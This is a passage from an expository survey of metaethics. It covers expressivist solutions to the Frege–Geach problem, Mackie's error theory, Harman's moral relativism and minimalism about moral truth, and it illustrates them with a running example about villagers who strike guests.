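The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* points out that a moral realist could also use the same pairs. She would add that one system of norms is correct, and that a moral claim is true if it holds at the pair made up of the actual world and that system. Gibbard needs no correct system, because he thinks that to rule out a system of norms is to refuse to accept it, not to believe that it is mistaken. The table is the same either way. It shows that moral arguments can be valid whether or not there is a correct code, but it does not show what state of mind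 a person is in when she rules out a system of norms.

### Three places for "not"

Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 and 2001 how difficult it is for expressivists to name these states of mind. Consider a villager who thinks that fishing at night is wrong. An expressivist will say that he disapproves of fishing at night. There are three places to put a "not" in the description of what he thinks:

- He does *not* think that fishing at night is wrong. (He may never have considered it.)
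- He thinks that fishing at night is *not* wrong. (He considers it permissible.)
- He thinks that *not* fishing at night is wrong. (He considers it a duty, perhaps because people are hungry.)

But "not" can go in only two places in "He disapproves of fishing at night". He may fail to disapprove of fishing at night, or he may disapprove of not fishing at night. Neither is the same as thinking that night fishing is permissible, so the expressivist has no attitude for "Fishing at night is not wrong" to express.

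"Fishing at night is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of something else, as Schroeder (2008) proves in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*. Suppose it expresses disapproval of X. If it contradicts "Fishing at night is wrong" because disapproving of incompatible things is inconsistent, then X must be incompatible with fishing at night. By the same reasoning, "Not fishing at night is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some Y that is incompatible with not fishing at night. Anyone who does X therefore does not fish at night, and anyone who does Y does, so nobody can do both X and Y. It would then be inconsistent to say both that fishing at night is not wrong and that not fishing at night is not wrong. But people who think both are permissible can consistently say this.

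Most expressivists therefore introduced a new attitude, tolerance, which they said "not wrong" expresses, and assumed that nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. Schroeder objects that this assumes what they had to explain. Two beliefs conflict when their contents are inconsistent, and so do two intentions. Tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes with the same content, so inconsistent contents can't explain why they conflict.

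The difficulty grows as sentences get longer. "Fishing at night is wrong and striking guests is wrong" needs a further attitude, its negation needs another, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted this consequence in 2006 and introduced a new kind of attitude for each way of building a sentence. Schroeder calls their system an "elegant list of the things that an expressivist view needs to explain".

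Gibbard's 1990 pairs at least give Unwin's three sentences different meanings, since a system of norms can permit night fishing without requiring it. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he replaced norms with complete plans, where for every act a person plans either to do it or not to do it. Such a planner is never indifferent, so for him "Not fishing is not the thing to do" is equivalent to "Fishing is the thing to do". Dreier proposed allowing planners to be indifferent, which fixes the formal problem if expressivists can explain how being indifferent differs from being undecided. But Schroeder replies that we still don't know what state "not wrong" expresses, only that it disagrees with the state "wrong" expresses.

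This demand may be too strict. Woods notes that attitudes that clash by their nature are familiar, since anyone can see that approving of an act clashes with disapproving of it. Mabrito (2009), in a review of Schroeder's book *Being For*, adds that nobody has fully explained why inconsistent beliefs clash either. If they clash because their aims cannot both be achieved, disapproval and tolerance might clash for the same reason. I don't think Schroeder's argument about "not" decisively answers this, though his complaint about the endless list of attitudes still has force.

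### Schroeder's repair: "being for"

Schroeder traced the trouble to a lack of structure. The state of mind described by "He thinks that grass is green" consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green. The "not" in "He thinks that grass is not green" fits between them. If the first sentence described a single unanalysable attitude towards grass, believing-green, there would be no place for the "not". Schroeder proposed dividing disapproval in the same way, into a general positive attitude that he calls being for and a relation such as blaming people for something.

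| What the villager thinks | His attitude |
|---|---|
| Fishing at night is wrong | He is for blaming people for fishing at night |
| (He does not think that it is wrong) | He is not for blaming people for fishing at night |
| Fishing at night is not wrong | He is for not blaming people for fishing at night |
| Not fishing at night is wrong | He is for blaming people for not fishing at night |

On this account, "wrong" and "not wrong" express the same attitude, being for, towards two inconsistent things: blaming and not blaming. The two judgments clash in the way that intending to do something clashes with intending not to do it, provided that being for is like intention in this respect.

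The village argument works too. Let A be blaming people for striking guests, and B be blaming people for getting their brothers to do it. Like Gibbard, Schroeder treats "If P, then Q" as "Not P, or Q". A villager who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion then has three attitudes:

- Line 1: she is for A.
- Line 2: she is for (not A, or B).
- The denial of line 3: she is for not B.

Nobody can do all of these things, because anyone who does A can satisfy "not A, or B" only by doing B, which "not B" rules out. So her attitudes are inconsistent by ordinary logic, whether or not she disapproves of having them together.

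Mabrito doubts that Schroeder's treatment of "or" describes the right state of mind. Suppose a villager is sure that either fishing at night or fishing in spring is wrong, but does not know which. On Schroeder's account, she is for blaming people for one or the other. That sounds as if she does not mind which one people are blamed for, but she cares very much and is trying to find out which is wrong.

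To explain sentences that mix moral and factual claims, Schroeder has to take the more radical step of saying that factual sentences also express being for. It is inconsistent, for example, to accept "Striking a guest is wrong or the net is in the boat" while denying both halves. Schroeder explains inconsistency as a single attitude towards inconsistent things, so both halves must express that attitude. On his proposal, to believe that the net is in the boat is to be for proceeding as if it is. Non-cognitivists, who began by contrasting moral attitudes with beliefs, now have to analyse belief as an attitude of the same kind.

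The word "not" then causes a second problem. By Schroeder's rule, "The net is not in the boat" should express being for *not proceeding as if* the net is in the boat. But a villager who does not know where the net is might be for that too, since she does not want to assume anything about its location. To believe that the net is elsewhere, she would have to be for *proceeding as if it is not* in the boat. Schroeder solves this by including a pair of states of being for in the meaning of every sentence. Mabrito reports that the resulting theory covers "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", but that Schroeder could not plausibly extend it to tense, "most" or words like "possibly".

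Schroeder is not an expressivist. He built the theory to find out what expressivism would commit its supporters to, and he concluded that it "should not inspire our confidence". This verdict applies to expressivism in general only if his construction is the best available. Schroeder makes a similar claim about negation, that only one account is open to expressivists, but Sinclair rejects it and defends two others. Expressivists can avoid analysing belief in terms of being for, and so avoid most of the theory's drawbacks, as long as it remains possible that different attitudes are by nature inconsistent with each other.

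### Hybrid theories: a belief and an attitude

Hybrid theorists hold that a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude, and they use the belief to explain the logic of moral arguments. On a simple version, "Striking a guest is wrong" expresses the belief that striking a guest has some descriptive property, such as breaking the peace, and disapproval of whatever has that property. The village argument then contains a factual one: striking a guest breaks the peace; if it does, getting your brother to do it breaks the peace; therefore, getting your brother to do it breaks the peace. Someone who asserts line 2 expresses disapproval of breaking the peace, but not of striking guests, because she has not said that striking guests breaks the peace. Anyone who accepts the premises already has the attitude that the conclusion expresses.

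Hybrid theorists disagree about what the property is. Daniel Boisvert and David Copp take slurs as their model. A slur describes people as members of a group and conveys contempt for them, no matter who uses it. If "wrong" works like this, everyone who uses it competently ascribes the same property. But it is hard to name a property that Hare's missionary and his islanders would both have in mind. Moral words also differ from slurs. Someone who uses a slur to report another person's belief usually conveys her own contempt, but a visitor who reports "She thinks that fishing at night is wrong" conveys no disapproval of his own.

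Michael Ridge and Stephen Barker instead let the property vary with the speaker's attitudes. If one villager disapproves of breaking the peace and another of causing pain, they ascribe different properties when they use "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a speaker's attitudes may change between the premises and the conclusion, which would bring back Geach's ambiguity. Hearers would also need to know a lot about a speaker's attitudes to work out what she had said.

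Some later versions, including Ridge's from 2014, treat a moral judgement as a single state made up of a matching belief and attitude. Two people can then make the same judgement even if one is thinking of peace and the other of pain. This makes their agreement easier to understand, but the belief alone no longer explains the logical relations between moral judgements.

If a hybrid theory is right, moral sentences are at least partly truth-apt. On a version where "wrong" ascribes breaking the peace, the village's rule about guests is true if striking guests breaks the peace. But, as in Stevenson's theory, the people across the bay could grant this and still reject the rule, because their attitudes differ. Woods asks how non-cognitivist such theories still are, given how large a role they give belief. A cognitivist could say that a moral sentence expresses only the belief, and that people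 normally take the speaker to have the attitude as well.

### Reasoning from attitudes to facts

In 2002 Cian Dorr raised an objection that may remain even if expressivists can explain validity. Suppose a villager does not know what the elders have decided about night fishing, but trusts them enough to accept "If fishing at night is wrong, the elders have forbidden it." She then comes to think that fishing at night is wrong, and infers that the elders have forbidden it. If non-cognitivists are right, only her attitude toward night fishing had changed when she drew this inference, so forming a belief about the elders on that basis looks like wishful thinking.

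A common reply is that the argument is valid, so someone who accepts its premises may draw its conclusion. Van Roojen answered in 2019 that logic only rules out combinations of judgements and does not settle which of them to give up. The villager could equally well drop her new disapproval or stop trusting the elders. She ought to decide on the evidence, so non-cognitivists have to explain how an attitude can fit the evidence well or badly. A cognitivist can treat the villager's moral judgement as a belief with good or bad grounds, like her belief about the elders.

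### Validity and truth

Schroeder points out that the Frege–Geach problem can be stated without the words "true" and "false". Non-cognitivists therefore cannot solve it just by adopting a thin notion of truth and calling moral sentences true. They still have to explain what moral words mean after "if", "not" and "wonders whether".

Geach's argument refutes the simplest theories, on which the meaning of "wrong" is just the act of condemning. It does not refute every form of non-cognitivism, because nobody has shown that an attitude or a system of norms could not supply the constant meaning. Woods thinks that expressivist accounts of language have "barely left their infancy", and warns against treating a problem they have not yet solved as one they cannot solve. The warning is fair, but cognitivists already have an account that works the same way for moral and factual words. Until expressivists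 can match it, the behaviour of moral words in longer sentences is good evidence that moral claims are truth-apt.

The validity of a moral argument is not evidence that any moral claims are true. Suppose the villagers reason that the sea god is angry, that if the sea god is angry the catch will fail, and that the catch will therefore fail. Their argument is valid, and "The sea god is angry" means the same in both premises, although there is no sea god. Validity is not evidence for realism over relativism either. The argument about guests would be just as valid if "wrong" meant "forbidden by our code" throughout.

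The truth of the argument's conclusion would not settle what anyone is to do, either. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's defence of moral realism, grants that realism is easy to establish, since standard metaphysics supplies moral properties along with all the others. It holds that the underlying difficulty concerns action, not truth or reference. A villager could agree that "wrong" names a property, and that sending her brother to strike the guest has that property, and still ask whether to send him.

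## Mackie's error theory and Harman's relativism, 1970s to 1990s

Suppose a villager agrees that sending his brother to strike a guest is wrong, but doesn't care. Kant thought the wrongness must still give him a reason not to do it. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get something they want, from categorical imperatives, which apply to them whatever they want, and he held that moral judgements are categorical. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot argued that moral judgements are no more categorical than statements about etiquette.

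Foot agrees with Kant that the moral "should" applies even to people who do not care about morality. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he is not going home after all, we withdraw the advice. But a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not withdraw the instruction on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there. Etiquette likewise requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who thinks this is nonsense. Yet we don't suppose that the rule by itself gives him a reason to comply. Foot could find no good argument that the moral "should" gives reasons to people who do not care about morality any more than the secretary's "should" gives them to the member.

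Some philosophers had argued that it is irrational to ignore morality. Foot replied that a man who says "Immoral, so what?" need not be breaking a rule he has accepted or defeating his own purposes. He "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", she wrote. She suspected that talk of morality's "binding force" reflects how strictly people teach it. Someone can feel that he has to obey a rule much as he can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards.

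Foot thought that people could keep moral rules because they care about others or about justice, as volunteers in a common cause, so her view is less of an attack on morality than it may sound. She observed that the citizens of Leningrad held out against the German siege without worrying that only their devotion to the city kept them going. Foot can still say that someone who has never cared about guests ought to care. She denies only that this "ought" gives him a reason he otherwise lacks.

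On this view, a moral code could be true of people who have no reason to obey it. "Striking a guest is wrong" could be true of the indifferent villager, just as "That is bad manners" can be true of a man who despises manners.

### Mackie's error theory

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary moral judgements claim exactly what Foot could not find. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he held that someone who calls an act wrong normally means to point to something "objectively prescriptive", a feature of the act that tells everyone not to do it, whatever they happen to want. Interpreters disagree about whether such a feature would have to motivate anyone who recognised it or only give everyone a reason. Either way, the argument is simple:

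1. Ordinary moral judgements include a claim that something is objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
3. So ordinary moral judgements include a false claim.

Mackie called this an error theory. Its first premise is about what people mean, where he sided with Moore against the emotivists. The second premise is about what the world contains, so no analysis of moral language could establish it. He gave two main arguments for it.

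The argument from relativity starts from the variety of moral codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* discusses his example of two cultures that disagree about monogamy. Mackie thought it more likely that their codes reflect their ways of life than that at least one of them has failed to see an objective truth about marriage. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes his suggestion that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not mainly the other way round.

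The usual reply is that different codes may apply the same basic principles to different circumstances or beliefs, as Larsson said of the people who burned their dead fathers and those who ate them. Mackie answered that people often react directly to particular acts rather than deriving their judgements from general principles, and that others react to the same acts quite differently. This is plausible psychology, but it does not show that none of the reactions is correct. Tracing a belief to a way of life does not show that the belief is false either. Fishing people, for example, have true beliefs about tides because of how they live. To complete the argument, Mackie has to show that moral facts, unlike tides, play no part in explaining what people believe about them.

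Reichardt (2015), in *Disagreement, Cognitive Command, and the Indexicality of Moral Truth*, also suspects that Mackie is inconsistent. Mackie finds it implausible that whole cultures fail to perceive the moral truth, yet on his own theory nearly everyone is mistaken about morality. Mackie could reply that a single mistake that everyone makes for the same reason is more plausible than a different distortion in almost every culture.

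Mackie's second argument, the argument from queerness, is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" (quoted on the study site Philosophy A Level), and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. A blow has a force and a direction, and it causes pain. It is hard to see how the blow could also contain a demand that nobody strike it. Mackie also asked how this demand would be connected to the blow's other features. People say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, but this "because" does not seem to express a logical or causal connection.

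Mackie expected his opponents to look for "companions in guilt", equally strange things that we accept anyway, such as numbers or necessity. Later realists have favoured reasons for belief as the example. If a fisherman sees that his net is rotten, he ought to believe that it is, whether or not he wants to. If facts never give people reasons that hold regardless of their desires, the evidence gives him no such reason to believe it, and Mackie's own arguments give no one such a reason to accept the error theory. An error theorist can answer that evidence shows only what is likely to be true, and that people have reason to follow it if they want true beliefs. But this answer is hard to accept, because most of us think a person who ignores the evidence is making a mistake even if he doesn't mind being wrong.

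Foot's paper suggests replying instead by denying the first premise. If "wrong" can apply to people without giving them reasons, wrongness need not be objectively prescriptive, and so need not be queer. The argument from queerness therefore depends on whether Mackie is right about what ordinary speakers claim, which psychologists have since investigated with surveys.

### Apples, sheepdogs and the village code

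Mackie allowed that some evaluations are objectively true or false. People grade apples and award prizes at sheepdog trials by agreed standards, and whether a dog meets those standards does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Whether a villager's conduct meets his village's code is objective in the same way. But Mackie denied that anything objective requires people to adopt one set of standards rather than another. Shepherds, for example, choose standards for sheepdogs to suit the work they want the dogs to do.

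Suppose the people across the bay let a host strike a guest who insults the host's dead parents, while the village forbids striking guests for any reason. If a host across the bay strikes such a guest, Mackie can accept that he did wrong by the village's standards, though not by his own people's. But if the villagers mean that the blow was wrong whatever standards anyone has adopted, they are claiming an objective prescription, which Mackie says does not exist.

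An error theorist can probably deny that the people across the bay are right when they say that the blow was not wrong, so the most permissive code does not become true by default. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, mentions a related standard puzzle. Error theorists want to reject only positive moral claims, but "required" and "permitted" can each be defined in terms of the other, so it is hard to say which is the positive one. Von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission helps with this. An error theorist must grant that the blow is weakly permitted, meaning that no objective prohibition covers it. But the people across the bay probably mean that a host is entitled to strike, which is a strong permission, and an objective entitlement would be as queer as an objective prohibition.

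Berker argues that Mackie never meant to reject moral claims wholesale. Philosophers now use "error theory" for the view that no act is right or wrong, and usually attribute this view to Mackie. Berker counts forty-six places in the first chapter where Mackie says that there are no objective values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. When Mackie defines his theory, he says that the claim to objectivity built into moral judgements is false. He also spends the later chapters of the book defending moral principles. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether he is wise and loving. On Berker's reading, the later chapters are consistent with the first, because Mackie thought that right and wrong exist but that people make them. In those chapters he asks which principles we want people to adopt.

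Berker supports his reading well from the text, though he concedes that it fits less well with a passage where Mackie considers saying that value statements "cannot be either true or false". But his reading also requires that a judgement can be true even if something built into it is false. For example, people once took it for granted that the sun moves round the earth, but it would be harsh to say that nobody before Copernicus said anything true about a sunrise. Harman based his relativism on a similar comparison.

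### Harman's tacit agreements

Harman, who taught at Princeton, also doubted that any moral rule gives everybody a reason to obey it. Foot had concluded that moral rules apply even to people who have no reason to follow them, but Harman concluded that the rules do not apply to such people.

Harman first defended his relativism in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), where he called it "a soberly logical thesis". Lomasky stresses in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979) that it covers only one class of moral judgements, which Harman called inner judgements. These include claims that a person ought to do something or that it was wrong *of* him to do what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains that an inner judgement implies that the person has motivating reasons to act, and that Harman thought people were likely to have such reasons only if they had tacitly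 agreed with others about what to do. On his view, we can still call someone outside the agreement evil, or call what he does a disaster.

Harman reports in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that he tried out the idea on his students. He asked them whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians to harm people, if the Martians did not care about human beings and had no reason whatsoever not to harm them. Some students said no. Others said yes, but changed their answer when Harman reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group replied that they had taken "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest, and that the Martians must have a moral one. Harman thought this last answer strongly suggested that a student was not a relativist. He does not mention Foot's answer, that harming people would be wrong and that the Martians may have no reason not to do it.

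Harman also used tacit agreement to explain why most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but the rich and strong would gain little from a rule of mutual aid, so people with unequal power will settle on a strict rule against harm and a weak duty to help. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, did not find this a convincing reason to give up nonrelativistic ethics. The bargain might explain why people believe in the two duties even if it isn't what makes them binding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, weak people may have been prudent to accept terms that have no moral authority over them, and something has to explain why anyone should keep an agreement.

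### The three relativisms of 1978

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman distinguished three theses that people often confuse. He raised an objection to each and tried to answer it.

| Thesis | What it says | Objection | Harman's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative moral relativism | Two people can be subject to different moral demands with no deeper moral demand to explain the difference | Something must explain the difference, and it will be a deeper moral demand | It may be rational for only one of them to accept the demand, and "Be rational" is not a moral demand |
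| Moral judgment relativism | "Wrong" refers implicitly to a person, group or set of demands, as "tall" refers to a comparison class | It turns real disagreements into verbal ones | Relativists who argue with each other assume that they share a morality |
| Meta-ethical relativism | Two judgements that really conflict can both be right | Whoever says so agrees with both sides and contradicts himself | Each judgement is right in relation to the morality of the person who makes it |

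Harman argued for the normative thesis from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, bad reasoning or some other non-moral defect. The second is that people can differ in which demands they accept even when none of them has such a defect. Harman cited the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, who did not seem to accept as strong a demand to spare animals needless suffering as middle-class Americans did. He also thought that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain, and that this need not come from ignorance or confusion.

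It follows that the moral demand not to kill does not apply to such a criminal. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the first assumption. Harman defends it by saying that moral demands, unlike legal ones, have to be acceptable to the people they apply to. But Foot disagrees, and her example of the club secretary shows that a demand can intelligibly apply to someone who has no reason to accept it. Harman says there is a strong case for the assumption but does not claim he can prove it.

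### Moral frameworks and motion

Harman gave his best-known formulation in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a book he wrote with Judith Jarvis Thomson, who opposed relativism. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes it in a seminar note, *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* Slightly simplified, the formula is:

*For the purpose of assigning truth conditions, "It is wrong of P to do D" is short for "In relation to moral framework M, it is wrong of P to do D."*

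A moral framework is a set of moral demands. The formula does not describe what speakers have in mind, since many believe they are stating absolute truths. Harman compares them to people who have never heard that motion is relative. Motion is always relative to something, so a boat can be moving in relation to the beach and at rest in relation to the man sitting in it. A child on the beach who says "The boat is moving" is right, even if she thinks motion is absolute, because she is responding to the boat's motion relative to the beach. Harman thought that people who make moral judgements similarly respond to what is right or wrong in relation to a framework, whether they realise it or not.

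Harman interprets many of the moral judgements that an error theorist considers false claims to objectivity as true relative judgements. In his 1996 chapters he wrote that it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that all judgements about mass or simultaneity before Einstein were false. He later conceded to a critic that the issue might be narrower than it looks. Suppose we had one word for judgements that are correct absolutely, which no moral judgement is, and another for judgements that are correct in relation to the speaker's framework, as many are. The two sides could agree about how both words apply and disagree only about which one means "true".

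### No single true morality

Harman's larger thesis is that there is no single true morality, meaning no set of moral demands that applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow. His argument is an inference to the best explanation. Some moral disagreements rest on such basic differences in outlook that reasoning cannot resolve them. An absolutist has to say that some of the people involved are badly placed to discover the truth. Harman found it more plausible that there is no absolute truth for them to discover.

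Disagreement alone does not establish Harman's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects objective morality can instead conclude that nobody has moral knowledge, or that moral judgements have no truth values. Harman's analogy with motion is also weakest where he most needs it. Physicists can calculate how a boat's motion in one frame of reference looks in another, and two observers who learn that they were using different frames no longer disagree. But villagers who learn that the people across the bay have a different code usually still object to the blow.

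Harman had told his seminar that the frameworks themselves are neither true nor false, and Stich raises a difficulty for this view. Suppose a person's framework includes the claim that it is wrong to kill animals for food. On a thin view of truth, accepting that claim commits her to calling it true, so she cannot also say that no framework is true. Harman replies that the move from accepting a claim to calling it true fails for relative claims. If Jack says "I am sick", Jill should not say that his remark is true if and only if she is sick. This reply works for remarks like Jack's, but it leaves unclear what a framework is made of, an objection Paul Boghossian later raised against Harman.

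David Wong, whose main books on the subject are *Moral Relativity* (1984) and *Natural Moralities* (2006), agrees that there is no single true morality but denies that every code is adequate. He thinks people developed morality to cooperate and to manage their own conflicting motives. Given human nature, only some codes can serve these purposes. An adequate morality needs norms of reciprocity, for example, because people will not go on helping those who never help them. It must also be justifiable to the people who live under it without telling them falsehoods, which rules out a code that subordinates some people by claiming that they are naturally inferior. More than one code meets these conditions, and Wong contrasts moralities centred on the good of the community with those centred on individual rights.

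The village's rule about guests probably passes Wong's tests. The rule across the bay may pass too, since guests there know what not to say and can expect the same protection when they are hosts. A code that let people strike guests for amusement would fail, because few would risk a visit. Wong can therefore call some codes mistaken even if everyone in a community accepts them. But a critic can ask why a code has to promote cooperation to be correct and not just useful. If Wong appealed to a universal duty to cooperate, he would bring back the kind of moral truth he rejects.

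### Do the two communities talk past each other?

On Harman's formula, the villager's "It was wrong of him to strike her" can be true in relation to the village's framework, while "No, it wasn't" is true in relation to the one across the bay. If that is all the two sides mean, they disagree no more than two people on the telephone in different places, one saying that it's raining and the other that it isn't. Reichardt argues that relativism reduces conversation between cultures to "unconnected monologues". He also finds it odd that, on this view, arguments within a society involve real mistakes but arguments between societies don't, although people use the same words in both. The oddity isn't decisive, since "It's raining" works the same way. But unlike the villagers, people on the telephone stop arguing once they realise that they are in different places.

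In 1978 Harman accepted part of the objection. He held that relativists who argue about what is wrong presuppose a shared morality. If they do not share one, in his view, they really are talking past each other and should stop. He also called it a misuse of language to judge a person by a morality the person does not accept. A villager who followed this advice could say that the blow was wrong by the village's code, but not that it was wrong of the host. If a host has lived on both sides of the bay and accepts both codes, both verdicts on him can be true. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the judgement people most want to make, that the host should not have done it.

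Relativists have two other options. They can say, following Stevenson, that the communities disagree in attitude, because they want hosts to behave differently. This explains why they go on arguing, but it means that the relative truth of their statements plays little part in the dispute. Or they can say that both sides assess the same claim by different standards. *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021) illustrates this second view with John, who says that stewed mushrooms are delicious, and Sara, who denies exactly what he asserts, although each may be right by their own standards. On this view the villagers do contradict the people across the bay, but neither side has made a mistake, so it is hard to see why either should try to correct the other.

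### The reply from theories of content

Mackie and Harman both assumed that communities with different moral codes disagree. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) questions this assumption. Suppose one community uses the word "wrong", and translators also use "wrong" for a word in another community's language. If the two words express different concepts, one community can assert what the other appears to deny without either believing anything false. To find out whether the communities share a concept, we need a theory of what gives people's beliefs their content.

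According to one well-known theory, the correct interpretation of people is, within certain limits, the one that makes most of their beliefs true. Dogramaci thinks that Harman tacitly relies on this principle when he refuses to accuse whole communities of error. Harman interprets everybody's judgements as true by adding a reference to a moral framework to what they say. Dogramaci observes that we could instead let the framework determine *which* property a community's word picks out, without making the framework part of what people say. One community's word "wrong" would then stand for a different property from its counterpart in another community, and both communities would mostly speak truly. Similarly, we don't need a relativist theory of food to explain how Aztecs said true things about avocados and ancient Egyptians said true things about olives.

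The two proposals differ over what would be true if people's minds were different. On the relativism Dogramaci has in mind, a perfectly consistent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people, because his reasons depend on his own framework. On Dogramaci's proposal, our claims about Caligula's reasons don't mention anyone's framework, so they remain true whatever he thinks. A villager can truly say that striking a guest would be wrong even if the whole village approved of it. Dogramaci answers the argument from queerness by arguing that any set of possible actions has a property that only its members share, so "wrong" always has a property to stand for.

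This blocks the step from disagreement to relativism. If Harman could appeal only to diversity and charitable interpretation, they would support Dogramaci's proposal at least as well. He adds that a rival theory of content, which makes people's beliefs as rational as possible instead of as true as possible, does not by itself settle whether the communities disagree.

But on this proposal the two communities still do not contradict each other. Neither do Hare's missionary and islanders, who were supposed to show that people with opposed codes can. Dogramaci accepts this, saying he has no firm intuition about whether distant peoples really disagree, and he allows that they may still disagree about what to do. This is harder to accept for two villages that trade, intermarry and quarrel about guests. He could reply that such close neighbours form a single community with a single concept, but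 he admits that the boundaries of communities are hard to specify.

Dogramaci considers the objection that we might have ended up with the wrong moral concepts, and replies that "wrong" and "right" in this objection are our own words, which already mean what they mean. The people across the bay can say the same of their words. Each community could then truly say that its own code is correct regardless of what anyone thinks, even though neither code is better supported than the other. The proposal also creates a difficulty for reformers, because it guarantees that a community's moral words are true of the things it typically applies them to. A villager who said that her people had always been wrong about guests would probably be saying something false, unless she could show that their verdicts on guests didn't fit how they normally used their moral words.

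## Whether calling a moral claim true adds anything: minimalism from the 1980s to today

Minimalists about truth reject an assumption that Mackie and Harman shared, that moral truth must consist in something, such as an objective prescription or a relation to a framework. They hold that a villager who says "It is true that striking a guest is wrong" says no more than one who says "Striking a guest is wrong".

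Minimalists rely on the equivalence schema:

*"p" is true if and only if p.*

If we replace "p" with the sentence about guests, we can argue as follows:

1. Striking a guest is wrong.
2. "Striking a guest is wrong" is true if and only if striking a guest is wrong.
3. So "Striking a guest is wrong" is true.

Line 2 is an instance of the schema, and minimalists think that anyone who understands "true" accepts it. A villager who condemns the blow can therefore call her judgement true in a single step. She can call it a fact just as easily, because minimalists treat "It is a fact that" as another way of saying the same thing. "True" is still useful because it lets people endorse claims without repeating them, as in "Most of what the elders said was true".

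Tiefensee (2010), in *Expressivism, Minimalism and Moral Doctrines*, explains why expressivists find minimalism attractive. They had seemed to need separate accounts of moral judgement and moral truth. If minimalists are right, an account of what people do when they judge that striking a guest is wrong also covers what they do when they call that judgement true.

The schema doesn't help anyone find out which moral claims are true, because using it this way requires a moral judgement to start from. A host across the bay who already accepts "Striking a guest who insults my dead parents is not wrong" can use it to conclude that the sentence is true. Schroeder (2008), in *the moral truth*, asks why someone who has no view about an act should accept that there is any truth about it. One answer is that she must at least accept "Either night fishing is wrong or it isn't", and the schema then commits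 her to saying that one of the two claims is true. But expressivists can give this answer only if they can explain why everyone must accept the "either ... or" sentence, which requires a solution to the Frege–Geach problem.

### Which sentences can be true

The schema does not apply to every string of words. "'Boo to striking guests!' is true" makes no sense, so minimalists have to say which sentences are truth-apt, meaning able to be true or false. As Schroeder notes, this is awkward for followers of Ayer, who thought that "Stealing is wrong" and "Boo, stealing!" have the same kind of meaning. Having the right grammar doesn't seem to be enough to make a sentence truth-apt. If it were, then "Bob is hiyo", a greeting Dreier invented, would be true for anyone who felt like greeting Bob. Gibbard answers that a truth-apt sentence must express a state of mind people can disagree with. One villager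 can disagree with another's plan or disapproval, but not with his headache or his greeting.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed two conditions for sentences to be truth-apt, or capable of being true or false. They must behave grammatically like assertions, so that people can use them after "not", "if" and "believes that", and there must be acknowledged standards for using them correctly. Wright argues in *Truth in Ethics* (1995) that moral sentences easily meet both conditions. Moral opinion has to survive criticism by quite refined standards, and moral arguments can be difficult and have surprising conclusions. For any sentences that meet the conditions, we can define a predicate that obeys the familiar principles about truth, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a claim can be justified without being true. Wright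 thinks nothing more is required of a truth predicate.

One of these principles is that a true claim corresponds to the facts, which sounds like realism. Wright shows that this principle follows almost entirely from the schema. If a sentence means that striking a guest is wrong, then things are as it describes them if and only if striking a guest is wrong. By the schema, the sentence is true under the same condition. So a villager can say that her claim corresponds to the facts without committing herself to anything beyond the claim.

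Wright also uses this approach against error theorists. They usually want to keep some distinction between good and bad moral claims, as Mackie did. Wright asks why they don't let that distinction define moral truth, instead of setting a standard for truth that every moral claim fails. An error theorist can answer that ordinary speakers mean to claim something more, and that a definition that leaves this out changes the subject. Wright allows that this answer might work but knows of no promising argument for it.

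His two conditions may be too easy to meet. There are correct and incorrect ways to greet people, so the conditions do not obviously exclude "Bob is hiyo". Timothy Williamson, whose objections Wright lists in *Realism, Pure and Simple* (1994), also denied that a sentence can have the content of an assertion so easily.

Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994), in *Minimalism and Truth Aptness*, took no side on whether truth is minimal but argued that truth-aptness is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reasoned from the platitudes that people use truth-apt sentences to make assertions and that assertions express beliefs. So a moral sentence is truth-apt only if it expresses a belief, and non-cognitivists deny that it does. Neither the grammar of "wrong" nor the standards for using it can settle whether moral sentences are truth-apt.

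Some minimalists replied that a belief is simply whatever state of mind a truth-apt sentence expresses. On this definition moral judgements are beliefs, but non-cognitivists can still ask whether a villager's judgement about guests is like her opinion that the net is in the boat, which she would give up if she found the boat empty, or more like her wish that the net were there. Jackson, Oppy and Smith seem right that we can't tell which from the grammar of moral sentences.

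### Wright's tests for more than minimal truth

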